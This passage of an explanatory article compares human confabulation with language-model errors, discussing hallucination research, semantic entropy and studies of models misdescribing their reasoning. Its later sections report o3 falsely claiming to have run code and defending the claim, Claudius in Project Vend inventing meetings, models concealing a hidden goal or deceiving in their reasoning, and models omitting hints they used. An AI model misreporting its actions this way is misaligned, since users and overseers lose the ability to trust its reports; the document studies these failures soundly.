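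This makes it difficult to exclude ordinary bias and error, though some cases are easy. Suppose a shopper learns about the experiment afterwards and says, "It must have been because it was on the right." If the real cause was the hand she was using, she has made an honest mistake, like the traveller with the wrong platform number, because she has good evidence for what she says. The director's bias is not a confabulation either, though her explanation of her choice might be. The bias would have influenced that choice even if nobody had asked her to explain it.

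Stereotypes are a harder case. Suppose a manager sincerely and confidently claims that tall people make better leaders, without realising that he has no good evidence for it. Only the fifth condition stops Hirstein's definition from counting him, and a great many other people, as confabulators, but that condition also excludes Freya.

Bortolotti's account excludes the manager on different grounds, because his claim is about tall people and not about the causes of his own attitudes or choices. The same restriction would also exclude the patient with the half-dollar and the patients who said they had raised both arms. Her account therefore cannot define all kinds of confabulation, though this is not a fault in an account of everyday explanations.

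Even among people's explanations of their own choices, Bortolotti's account may count more as confabulation than people normally would. A man might turn down a job because he disliked the interviewer, but sincerely say he did so because of his horoscope. Most people would call him superstitious, but he meets Bortolotti's two criteria for confabulation because he is ignorant of a key cause of his choice and his explanation of it is ill-grounded.

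## Language models that invent facts

On 11 May 2025, researchers asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI computer scientist who was one of the researchers, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) presents these answers as an example of *hallucination*, the common name for a fluent model output that is false or unsupported.

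They also asked three models, without web search, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and dated it to 2002. DeepSeek gave a different title and 2005, and a Llama model gave a third title and 2007. All the titles and years were wrong.

Like the retired office worker's inventory, these answers are specific and plausible, and their wording suggests no doubt. Many writers have therefore borrowed the word "confabulation" for them, but disagree about which errors it covers. Some of their critics think that no word for a human mental state is suitable.

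### From a question to a date

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, define it as a probability distribution over sequences of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. To answer a question, the program computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For example, if "03" has a 10% probability as the start of a date and "07" then has a 20% probability, the answer "03-07" has a 2% probability, ignoring the hyphen.

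Pantsar and Fabry (2024) explain in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes* that a chatbot can choose at random among the most probable tokens instead of always picking the most likely one, which makes its text vary more like human writing. The same question can therefore produce 3 July one time and 15 June the next, although the model has not changed.

Developers usually train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, they adjust it to match a huge collection of text. In *post-training*, they refine it, often partly to reduce false answers.

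### Why training can favour a guess

Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining leads to errors even if every statement in the text is true. Their proof compares producing statements with judging them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are true ones from the training text and the other half are false ones chosen at random. Any language model can take this test, if one counts a statement as "judged true" whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. The proof shows that

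error rate when generating ≥ 2 × (error rate when judging) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − (calibration error).

The last two terms are often small. For example, there are 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, and Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining keeps the calibration error low, meaning roughly that the model's probabilities match how often things occur in the text. When both terms are small, a model that misjudges 10% of the statements on the test will produce false ones at least about 20% of the time.

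Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model has to learn each one separately, whereas spelling is easier to judge because it mostly follows patterns. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

This doesn't make errors inevitable. A model that always output "I don't know" would make none, but it would match human writing very badly. The proof also applies only to pretraining. To explain why models still invent facts after post-training, Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that picks a birthday at random scores 1/365 of a point on average, more than it would by abstaining. If the tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the expected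 score only when the model was more likely to be right than wrong. Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising "I don't know", because they doubt that a few extra tests for hallucination would change what developers aim for.

The argument about scoring convincingly explains why models have an incentive to guess, but it doesn't show how much of any model's guessing comes from that incentive. It also makes it harder to defend calling the three birthdays confabulations. Kalai and colleagues compare models to students who bluff in exams by submitting plausible answers in which they have little confidence, and a student who knows she is bluffing is not confabulating. This kind of scoring also rewards readiness to answer, but most of the confabulating patients whom Schnider asked about things that do not exist were not especially ready to answer.

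### Semantic entropy

The three birthdays were all wrong, and they also differed from one another. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) call an answer a confabulation if it is both wrong and *arbitrary*, meaning that it varies with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used to pick tokens. In their example, a model was asked about the target of the drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D.

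To find such questions, Farquhar and colleagues put each question to the model ten times and measured how widely the *meanings* of the answers varied. A second language model sorted the answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. If *p* is the share of the answers in a group, then in the simplest version

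semantic entropy = −Σ *p* ln *p*,

where the sum runs over all the groups.

Suppose ten answers to a question about someone's birthday fall into four groups: four for 3 July, three for 15 June, two for 1 January and one for 9 May. The semantic entropy is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 1.28 nats (the unit for entropy with natural logarithms). It would be 2.30 nats if all ten dates were different and zero if they were all the same, even if that date was wrong.

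The formula doesn't depend on which answers are true. If the person really was born on 3 July, the entropy is still 1.28, and a user who sees one of the ten answers at random has a 40% chance of seeing a true one. That answer would come from the same scattered set as the six false ones, which makes it a good candidate for a veridical confabulation. Farquhar's definition excludes it because it isn't wrong, but the entropy score can't exclude it because the score is calculated for the question as a whole.

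The method worked fairly well on the models of its time. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets. Given a randomly chosen right answer and a randomly chosen wrong one, semantic entropy rated the right one as more reliable about 79% of the time, against 50% by chance. The best of the three methods they compared it with did so 70% of the time. Some of its mistakes came from how it sorted answers into groups. When a model dated the launch of a television service to "1998" on one attempt and "1 October 1998" on others, the method put these in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

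Semantic entropy also misses any error that a model makes every time. Sebastian Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic" in doing something bad. He and his co-authors deliberately excluded such errors from their definition of confabulation. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), a blog post from their research group, OATML, criticizes the use of "hallucination" for almost every kind of error. A model that repeats a common misconception from its training text has a different problem from one that picks a date at random, and Farquhar and his colleagues think the two need different remedies.

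Applied to people, this definition would divide patients with Korsakoff's syndrome oddly. A patient who names a random weekday when asked the day would be confabulating whenever he was wrong, but one who always says "Tuesday" would never be confabulating, because his semantic entropy is zero.

### Answers that stay wrong

Yarin Gal, one of Farquhar's co-authors, later co-wrote a paper with a very different definition. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) start from a question that a model has got wrong. They reword it, vary the instructions and change the settings that control how the model picks tokens, but they add no hints. If any attempt produces the right answer, they call the original error a *semantic illusion*, a term from research on people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it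 was Noah. If no attempt is right but at least one expresses doubt, the error counts as *expressed uncertainty*. It counts as a confabulation only if every attempt is wrong and none expresses doubt.

The wrong answers don't have to be identical, so the three birthdays might count as confabulations on both definitions. The sotorasib answers are Farquhar's example of confabulation, but Kim and colleagues would call the mistake a semantic illusion instead, because the model sometimes got the target right.

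Their test is meant to show whether a model has the relevant knowledge and just fails to use it, but lucky guesses can distort the result. If a program that names weekdays at random gets the first question wrong, it has a 79% chance of being right at least once in ten further attempts, and its error would then count as a semantic illusion. For a program that guesses birthdays at random, the chance is only about 3%. Both programs are guessing blindly, so the label depends mainly on how many answers are possible. Kim and colleagues recognise part of this problem, noting that extra attempts can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of confabulations is an upper limit.

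They tested two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, on factual questions with no sources to consult. Of the questions that the models first got wrong, 36% were confabulations, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. Even the semantic illusions were stubborn errors. On the typical question of this type, Gemma gave the right answer to only 17% of the paraphrases and Llama to 13%, so the models failed more than four times out of five on questions that they could sometimes answer. (A rate this low is close to the one in seven of someone guessing weekdays, but most trivia questions have far more than seven possible answers, so luck can hardly explain it.)

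These figures come from questions that the models had already missed, so they are not error rates for language models in general. Error rates depend heavily on the choice of questions. Farquhar and colleagues had to withhold the passages that contained the answers, because their models made too few mistakes to study when given the passages.

Kim and colleagues then added an instruction inviting the model to output "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Confabulations fell from 36% of the errors to 4%, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2% to 32%. These figures overstate how often the models admitted doubt, because a single admission among all the attempts at a question was enough to reclassify it, even if the model invented an answer on nearly all the remaining attempts.

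The distinction matters for correcting errors, because confabulations were much harder to correct than semantic illusions. Methods that supply a model with outside information corrected about a fifth of the confabulations, and the other methods corrected almost none.

### One word for several errors

Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, uses "confabulation" in another sense. Marín represents questions and answers as points in a mathematical space, where texts with similar vocabulary and structure lie close together. An answer is a confabulation if it lies outside the region of plausible answers to the question, as one that invents an institution or mechanism might. "Sydney" is a wrong answer to "What is the capital of Australia?", but it lies in the same region as "Canberra", so Marín classes it as a factual error, not a confabulation.

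To collect examples, Marín had a non-expert write answers to 212 questions from memory. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 works, this person might describe the repair of misfolded proteins. Marín calls the procedure "provoked confabulation", after the clinical term. But someone who writes down whatever comes to mind, knowing that she doesn't have the answer, is in the same position as the experimental participants who had to invent a theft.

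| Output | Farquhar and colleagues | Kim and colleagues | Marín |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several wrong dates for one birthday | Confabulation | Confabulation, if no attempt is right or admits doubt | Factual error |
| Right on some attempts and wrong on others, as with sotorasib | Confabulation, when wrong | Semantic illusion | Probably a factual error |
| "Sydney" on every attempt, however one asks | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Factual error |
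| CRISPR as protein repair on every attempt | Not a confabulation | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Wang, Preiß and colleagues (2025) use the word most loosely in *ReFACT*, defining scientific confabulation as fluent and plausible scientific text that is false. To produce 1,001 examples, they took good answers from a science forum and instructed a language model to make them false by reversing a claim or swapping a term, such as "RNA" for "DNA". This definition would also cover a forger's work if it was about science and well written.

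The term "hallucination" is no clearer. Kim and colleagues looked at papers from five leading conferences that used the word in their titles and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 thought researchers should distinguish hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work.

### Three birthdays and six conditions

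None of these technical definitions depends on whether the model believes its answer. Hirstein's six conditions include belief, and one can apply them by putting DeepSeek in Jan's place and taking *p* to be the claim that Kalai was born on 3 July.

The first condition, that she claims *p*, seems the least troublesome. Hirstein counts pointing and drawing as claims, and the model answered a question about a date with a date. Because the researchers had told it to respond only if it knew, giving any date also implied that it knew. A reader would take the output as a claim and could be misled by it as by a person's claim, even if one objects that only someone who means something can claim anything.

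Whether a model believes the facts it invents is much more doubtful. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* treats incompatible answers to the same question as a sign that a model has no stable belief about it. This sign isn't decisive, since a man with severe amnesia might believe that it is Tuesday and, an hour later, that it is Friday. But his state of mind may have changed in that hour, whereas researchers can run a model again from exactly the same starting point, so that only the random draw differs. If the draw alone determines whether the model answers 3 July or 15 June, it is hard to see how the model already believed either. A model that answered "Sydney" on every attempt would be a better candidate for having a false belief, but Farquhar's definition excludes that kind of error.

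A belief might also form after the draw. Once a model has produced a date, it computes the next tokens from text that includes that date. Kim and colleagues cite research in which models elaborated on their earlier errors. HW did something similar when he explained his four grown children by saying that they were adopted. But this elaboration follows a first false answer, and DeepSeek gave only the date.

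The third condition, that the thought is ill-grounded, is the easiest to establish, at least if we set aside whether a language model has thoughts. Three attempts produced three wrong dates, so the process that produced them is an unreliable way to find Kalai's date of birth.

The fourth and fifth conditions are that Jan does not know her thought is ill-grounded, and that she should. Evidence from inside the models bears on these conditions. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its answers are accurate. Farquhar and colleagues trained a simple program to predict from a model's final internal state whether it had answered correctly, and it worked, though less well on unfamiliar kinds of question. Marín cites a 2023 study by Azaria and Mitchell in which a similar method scored 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.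 Kim and colleagues found that among methods based on uncertainty, those that read internal signals detected confabulations best, and those that relied on the model's wording did worst.

A researcher can read such a signal even if the model doesn't know what it indicates, just as a blood test can show that a patient is anaemic when the patient has no idea. A better test of the model's own knowledge is to show it several of its answers and ask whether the main one is true. Farquhar and colleagues tried this too, after giving the model some worked examples. The results were well above chance and seemed to improve in larger models. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that models are rather good at knowing what they don't know, but "they just don't know they know what they don't know".

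If this is right, the model may well meet the fourth condition, because it has information that bears on its answer and fails to use it, much as HW did. The fifth is harder to apply, because Hirstein ties "should" to a properly working brain, and a model that guesses may be working exactly as it was trained to. By its users' standards, however, DeepSeek should not have answered, since the researchers had told it to answer only if it knew. The experiment with "I don't know" suggests that some models can meet this standard at least occasionally.

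Finally, Jan must be confident. Kim and colleagues call a response confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. "03-07" meets that definition, but so would a bluffing student's answer. If confidence means giving one answer a much higher probability than the alternatives, then a model whose answers are spread across many dates is not confident. In patients, a confident tone and conviction seem to go together, but a model can sound confident without strongly favoring any one answer.

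### "Hallucination", "confabulation" or "bullshit"

Most people who prefer "confabulation" start by objecting to "hallucination". A hallucination is a perceptual experience without an external cause. In *Borrowing Carefully*, a letter in the medical journal NEJM AI, Vannacci (2026) argues that the word therefore wrongly places the error in perception. Vannacci would also distinguish ordinary from delusional confabulation in AI systems. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) had already argued for "confabulation" in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, hoping that a more precise metaphor would help researchers and the public understand the technology.

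According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, Smith and colleagues also drew a comparison with the brain, linking confabulation to weak monitoring by the right hemisphere, which lets the left produce fluent stories that do not fit the situation. This recalls Gazzaniga's interpreter and the chicken shed. The comparison works well enough as an image of unchecked text, but language models have no hemispheres, so it is not evidence that their errors and human confabulation have a common cause.

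Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) list two further reasons people give for preferring "confabulation". The term is less stigmatising for people with mental illness, and it also applies to healthy people. They also defend the errors themselves, in *Confabulation: The Surprising Value of Large Language Model Hallucinations*. In three collections of dialogue, a program that scores how much a text resembles a story gave higher average scores to hallucinated responses than to truthful ones. Sui and colleagues conclude that models share a human impulse to make sense of things by telling stories. The support for this is thin. In the first collection, where hallucinated responses averaged 0.62 and truthful ones 0.52, people rather than models wrote the hallucinated responses. In the collection whose false responses all came from ChatGPT, the averages were 0.655 and 0.638. The conclusion also doesn't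 explain invented answers that aren't stories, such as "03-07".

Some writers prefer "confabulation" because they liken a model's errors to gaps in memory. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad also prefers the word, but in *On LLM "Hallucination" vs "Confabulation"* (2025), a published exchange with the chatbot Claude, he argues that it fits some of these errors for reasons that have nothing to do with memory. He points to Capgras syndrome, in which patients believe that an impostor has replaced someone they know, and to Cotard syndrome, in which patients may believe that they are dead. (Many doctors would call both delusions.) He also sees a large difference, in that patients have feelings and may deny the evidence or become aggressive when contradicted, whereas Claude feels nothing and its training makes it concede at once and apologise. The contrast is less sharp with amnesic patients,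 some of whom also give way at once.

*Black Box Warning*, an article about using language models in the treatment of infectious diseases, uses "confabulations" for coherent and confident but incorrect statements. It predicts that clinicians will recognise these errors more easily by that name, which some doctors already know. GPT-3.5, for example, advised starting HIV drugs immediately in a patient who also had a fungal infection of the brain's lining, although a clinical trial had shown that this increases deaths. In a 2024 guide to the risks of generative AI, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also used "confabulation" for false content that a system presents confidently. Both uses include errors that a model makes every time, which Farquhar's excludes.

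In *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater prefer the term "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, whereas a liar wants to hide it. Hicks and colleagues distinguish *hard* bullshit, in which the speaker intends to mislead the audience about what he is up to, from *soft* bullshit, which requires no such intention. They are confident that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind, because its makers designed it to produce text that looks factual without any concern for whether it is true.

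A passage from Frankfurt quoted in Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* makes clear that bullshit, like confabulation, need not be false. But that makes the word less useful for sorting a model's answers, because if indifference to truth is enough, a model is bullshitting both when it names Paris as the capital of France and when it invents a birthday. "Ill-grounded" at least allows for a difference between the two. In Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, the same three philosophers write that nothing about the process checks whether the text is true. This is a fair description of picking tokens by probability, but it gives too little weight to the evidence that models carry internal signals of their own accuracy.

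The proposal to call this output bullshit also faces the problem of attributing mental states to language models. In *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, Fisher (2024) observes that the various definitions of bullshit all assume that bullshitters have mental states. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit requires a speaker with an agenda, and that ChatGPT has none.

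### Objections that do not depend on memory

Pantsar and Fabry reject all three words. They argue that a metaphor can fail because the two things are too unlike, because nobody can work out which features correspond, or because the thing it borrows from is unclear. They say "confabulation" fails in the last way, since researchers still do not agree on what it means in people. They prefer to call a chatbot's mistakes "inaccurate" or "wrong".

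They are right about the disagreement, but they concede that a writer can avoid it by choosing one sense of the word. They try Robins's mnemonic confabulation, in which a person seems to remember an event, and object that chatbots have no personal past to misremember. This objection is strong against anyone who describes a model as filling gaps in its memory the way an amnesic patient does. It doesn't work against someone who uses the word in the broad sense, because a paralysed patient who says that he has just raised his arm isn't claiming to remember an event either.

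Pantsar and Fabry raise another objection, about purpose rather than memory. They see an emerging consensus that a key purpose of confabulation is to make sense of events that matter to the speaker, and they find no evidence that chatbots do this. That purpose may well explain HW's story about his marriage, and perhaps the reasons a company director gave for hiring Tim. It is hard to see in the case of the patient who called a half-dollar a cigarette lighter, and Hirstein's definition doesn't require it. His definition also doesn't mention the feelings that Harnad finds missing, unless confidence is one of them.

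Even if the definition of confabulation leaves out memory, it remains doubtful that a language model meets Hirstein's second condition, which requires belief whatever the claim is about. Researchers can avoid this problem by defining confabulation purely by a model's outputs, as Kim and colleagues do, which is sensible for comparing ways to correct errors. But such a definition, like Coltheart and Turner's, cannot distinguish a confabulator from someone who is only guessing.

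## Language models that misdescribe their own actions and reasoning

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, correctly answered that 36 + 59 is 95. When researchers at Anthropic asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. But the researchers had already traced the model's computation and found that it used a different method.

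A model's account of itself is harder to check than an invented birthday, which anyone can compare with a birth certificate, because someone has to find out what the model did. A log may be enough to check a model's claim that it ran a program, but to check its description of its reasoning, researchers have to examine its internal activity.

### Carrying the one

To trace the sum, the researchers broke the model's activity down into *features*, each of which becomes active for something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then graphed how features influenced one another on the way to the answer, and found two parallel routes. One estimated the total by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a number near 92. The other used only the last digits, and worked like an entry in a memorised table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number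 ending in 5. Together the two routes give 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

A graph like this could be plausible but false, so the researchers also interfered with the model. The same table entry had become active when the model completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, from 1995. When they replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, which ends in 8, as the sum of 9 and 9 does. They also checked that the same features produced the 95 in the conversation where the model gave its explanation.

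The explanation was partly right, since the model did combine a 6 with a 9, but as far as the graph shows, it did not carry a 1. The researchers think the model learned to add and to explain addition by separate processes. Training directly shaped how it adds, but it learned to explain addition by imitating people's explanations in its training text, which usually include carrying the 1. Nisbett and Wilson had given a similar account of how the shoppers explained their choice of stockings.

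The model was probably not lying. It had no obvious reason to hide its method, and nobody has shown that it had information about the method that it could have reported instead. Its explanation can count as a confabulation even if the model was only continuing a familiar pattern of text, because a language model continues text whenever it outputs anything, including the correct answer. That classification depends on whether the process the model described had any influence on the description. One way to find out, based on Bernecker's test for memory, is to check whether the explanation would have been different if the model had added the numbers differently.

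The researchers ran a related test on a harder problem that required the cosine of 23423, which the model cannot work out directly. In one version, the model wrote that it had used a calculator, though it did not have one. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation, but their method could have missed one. In another version, the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and gave 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to fit. On an easier problem, it found the correct square root of 0.64 whatever answer the user suggested.

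This is good evidence that the cosine "calculation" was not what it appeared to be. It doesn't show whether the model was dishonest, because the graph shows where the 0.8 came from but not whether anything in the model represented the working as fake.

### Code that never ran

In 2025 the research lab Transluce tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, a *reasoning model*, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The model had no tool for running code, but it claimed to have run some. When challenged about such claims, it defended them, in one case by saying it had used a laptop outside the chat. Later models still have this problem. Anthropic's February 2026 safety report on Claude Opus 4.6 includes a case study on misrepresenting tool results.

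Someone who lies about running a program usually wants credit for work they have not done. A model could have learned to do the same if people rated its answers more highly when they seemed to rest on a real calculation. But some of o3's false claims did not make its answers seem better supported. One user complained that o3 claimed to have needed a weekend to read documents it had read in 36 seconds. The user pointed out that a person given the same task could have said this truthfully, and concluded that o3 was improvising the part of a human assistant and filling in the details.

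In work from November 2025 on detecting lies, Anthropic counts a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) also requires an incentive to deceive. Its experiments give a model such an incentive, for example by having it play a salesperson who must sell a product by any means, and measure how often it departs from an answer it knows. Both definitions face the same difficulty as Hirstein's second condition. If language models have no beliefs, o3 neither lied about the code nor confabulated in Hirstein's sense.

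A reasoning model's written reasoning sometimes contains direct evidence of intent to deceive. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out an algorithm exactly as written and report the result. They note that hallucination, eagerness to please and deliberate deception can all look the same when an ordinary model claims to have finished a task it could not do. With reasoning models, they found that certain difficult requests often led to written reasoning that showed an intention to deceive.

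Such statements seem to be rare outside tests of this kind. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a long-running project in which 16 models worked as *agents*, using computers to carry out tasks, for dozens to hundreds of hours each. The models produced many self-serving falsehoods, but the project's staff had not noticed any case in which a model stated that it intended to lie and then did so. This is only weak evidence that the models did not intend to deceive, because a model's written reasoning often omits things that affect its answers.

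A model's internal activity may be a better guide. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) used it to look for "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes to be false. With it, they could distinguish between two models that denied having the same hidden goal when only one of them had it.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth* describes how an OpenAI team trained a version of GPT-5 to confess when it had violated its instructions. Such a confession is weaker evidence of a lie than a pathological liar's admission, because the model may have learned to confess whenever a task resembles ones where violations are common.

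### The shopkeeper in the blue blazer

In early 2025, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and exchanged messages with customers. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once.

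On the afternoon of 31 March, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. During the night it claimed to have gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign the contract with Andon Labs. The next morning it promised to deliver products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After Anthropic employees objected that a language model cannot wear clothes or carry anything, Claudius tried to send many emails to the company's security staff.

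Claudius resembled, in some ways, the patients who act on their confabulations. Like Schnider's retired psychiatrist, it was wrong about its own role in a real place. Its claims were also fairly coherent, since someone who could visit an office to sign a contract could also deliver a drink.

The comparison works less well for Claudius's actions. The dentist left the hospital, but Claudius could not deliver anything, so its promise to do so was only another claim. Its emails to security, which its email tool could not send to the outside world, were attempts at action, but it wrote them after employees had challenged it and the confusion about its identity had apparently alarmed it. Sending them was more like a reaction to being contradicted than an attempt to carry out a false belief, which is what the dentist did when he set off for his clinic.

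Claudius noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that never took place, in which it had supposedly learned that someone had modified it as a joke to believe it was a person. Claudius gave this explanation to the baffled employees and went back to running the shop. The invented meeting allowed it to drop its mistake, unlike HW's story about adopting his children, which had allowed him to keep his mistake about his marriage.

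A liar would be unlikely to promise customers a visit when they would soon see that it had not happened. Role-play is a more serious alternative to confabulation than lying. Anthropic writes that Claudius seemed to start "roleplaying as a real human", and an address from a television series could easily come from text about people. But an actor can usually stop when interrupted, so Claudius's alarm counts slightly against role-play, though a model playing a frightened person would also produce alarmed text. Anthropic does not know what set off the episode, but it mentions that parts of the setup were deceptive. For example, Claudius's instructions said it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack.

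### Planted thoughts

Some of what models report about themselves does depend on what is happening inside them. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by planting a state in the model, so that he knew what a correct report would be. He recorded the model's activity when it was about to discuss a particular word, subtracted its average activity for other words, and added the resulting pattern to its activity in a new conversation. He then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about.

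At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released Claude models claimed to detect one. In the successful trials, Opus 4.1 reported an injection before it had written any text from which it could have inferred one.

Lindsey counts a model's report about itself as introspection only if it is accurate and depends on the state it describes. That influence must also be internal, so that the model is not just drawing conclusions from its own earlier output. A model that calls itself a "transformer-based language model" is accurate, but it may have learned the phrase in training without inspecting anything. The account of carrying the 1 fails the accuracy requirement.

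In another experiment, Lindsey got a model to invent a reason. He asked it to name the word that came to mind when it read a certain sentence, but filled in an unrelated word himself, such as "bread". When he asked whether it had meant to give that answer, it normally said the answer was an accident. But if he also injected the pattern for "bread" into its activity from before the answer, it accepted the word as intended and made up an explanation of why bread had come to mind. The claim about its intention depended on an internal state, although one Lindsey had tampered with, but the explanation had no basis. In choice blindness experiments, by contrast, the experimenter changes only the photograph.

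Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar mixture when they repeated the injection test with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen and Llama. Qwen detected an injection in 53.9% of trials in the part of the network where detection worked best, but it named the right concept in at most 13.9% of trials in any part. Of its 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual but make up what it is, and they compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people. The models were also rather suggestible, and in 29% of trials at one setting, Qwen claimed to feel as though it had hands.

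Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that detecting an injection amounts to introspection. In Lindsey's test, a model's state is unusual in exactly the trials where someone has tampered with it, so a model could pass by reacting to anything unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials where the wording of the prompt, without any injection, pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often mistook these for injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, again found no false alarms in trials without an injection, but this does not answer the objection because nothing in those trials was unusual.

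The objection is good if the question is whether models monitor their own thoughts, but it matters less for confabulation. A report that something is wrong can be well-grounded if it comes from a reliable detector, even a crude one, but the report "apple" is still ill-grounded.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, come closest to testing explanations like the one about carrying the 1, because they compare how a model makes decisions with how it describes them. They trained an open model with 32 billion parameters to choose products for 100 fictional people, such as washing machines for "Gregor Samsa". Each person had random weights for five attributes, including noise and price, but during training the model saw only which product each person would choose. The researchers later asked the model, in separate conversations, how much each attribute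 counted.

| Stage of training | Match between its choices and the hidden weights | Match between its descriptions and its own choices |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Late | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The figures are correlations, so 1 would be a perfect match. At the early stage, the model had mostly learned how to choose but described its choices badly. Later its descriptions became accurate, although nobody had trained it to give them.

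Atkinson and colleagues built 32 pairs of models. The two models in each pair chose about equally well, but one was good at describing itself and the other was poor at it. The researchers measured which parts of what each model had learned affected its choices and which affected its descriptions. These parts overlapped more in the good self-describers, with an average similarity of 0.34 against 0.08. Researchers can therefore look for a common cause of a model's choices and descriptions without knowing whether the descriptions are true. However, the result is an average difference between models with artificial preferences, so researchers cannot yet use it to judge a single explanation from an ordinary chatbot.

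Other results are mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview, cites an experiment in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. It also cites one in which models' judgements about grammar matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that leading models have some privileged access to how they would behave. *Don't Ask* (2026) finds that models' numerical ratings of their internal states respond to those states, but that the question itself disturbs them.

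### Missing records and omitted reasons

Project Vend fits the memory sense of confabulation best. Claudius described particular past events, the conversation with Sarah and the visit to Evergreen Terrace, and it had notes it could have consulted. Those notes came to include the invented meeting. If Claudius had read them a week later and described the meeting again, its claim would have been more like that of the traveller who trusts a misprinted timetable, because it would have had a written record to rely on.

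The other cases fit less well. At the time, OpenAI's system discarded o3's written reasoning after each answer. If a user then asked how the model had got its result, it had access to the visible conversation but not the reasoning, so even an honest model would have had to reconstruct what it had done. The missing reasoning could explain o3's later excuses, but not a false claim in its first answer. Letting the model keep its reasoning and asking again would show how much the loss matters.

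The addition case is less clear. The "bread" experiment suggests that a model can draw on its internal activity from earlier in a conversation, so some trace of the sum may have remained. But nobody has shown that this trace included the method in a form the model could report. If it didn't, the model had no memory of the method to get wrong. The model that chose washing machines is a clearer example of a false report without misremembering. It was asked how it weighed noise and price in general, and its early answers were wrong about that without referring to any past event.

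A broad definition can cover all these cases, as well as the split-brain patient's explanation of the shovel, because it requires only an ill-grounded claim and not a record of the past. As with invented birthdays, it is doubtful whether the models meet the other conditions, especially belief.

Even a broad definition of confabulation does not cover a reason that a model leaves out. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes experiments in which researchers planted hints about the answer in the question. The models used the hints but acknowledged them in only a minority of their written reasoning. Suppose a model picks option B because of a hint and then gives a sound argument for B. If the argument also helped produce the answer, the account is incomplete but not necessarily false. If it did not, the model has invented a reason, as in the cosine example.

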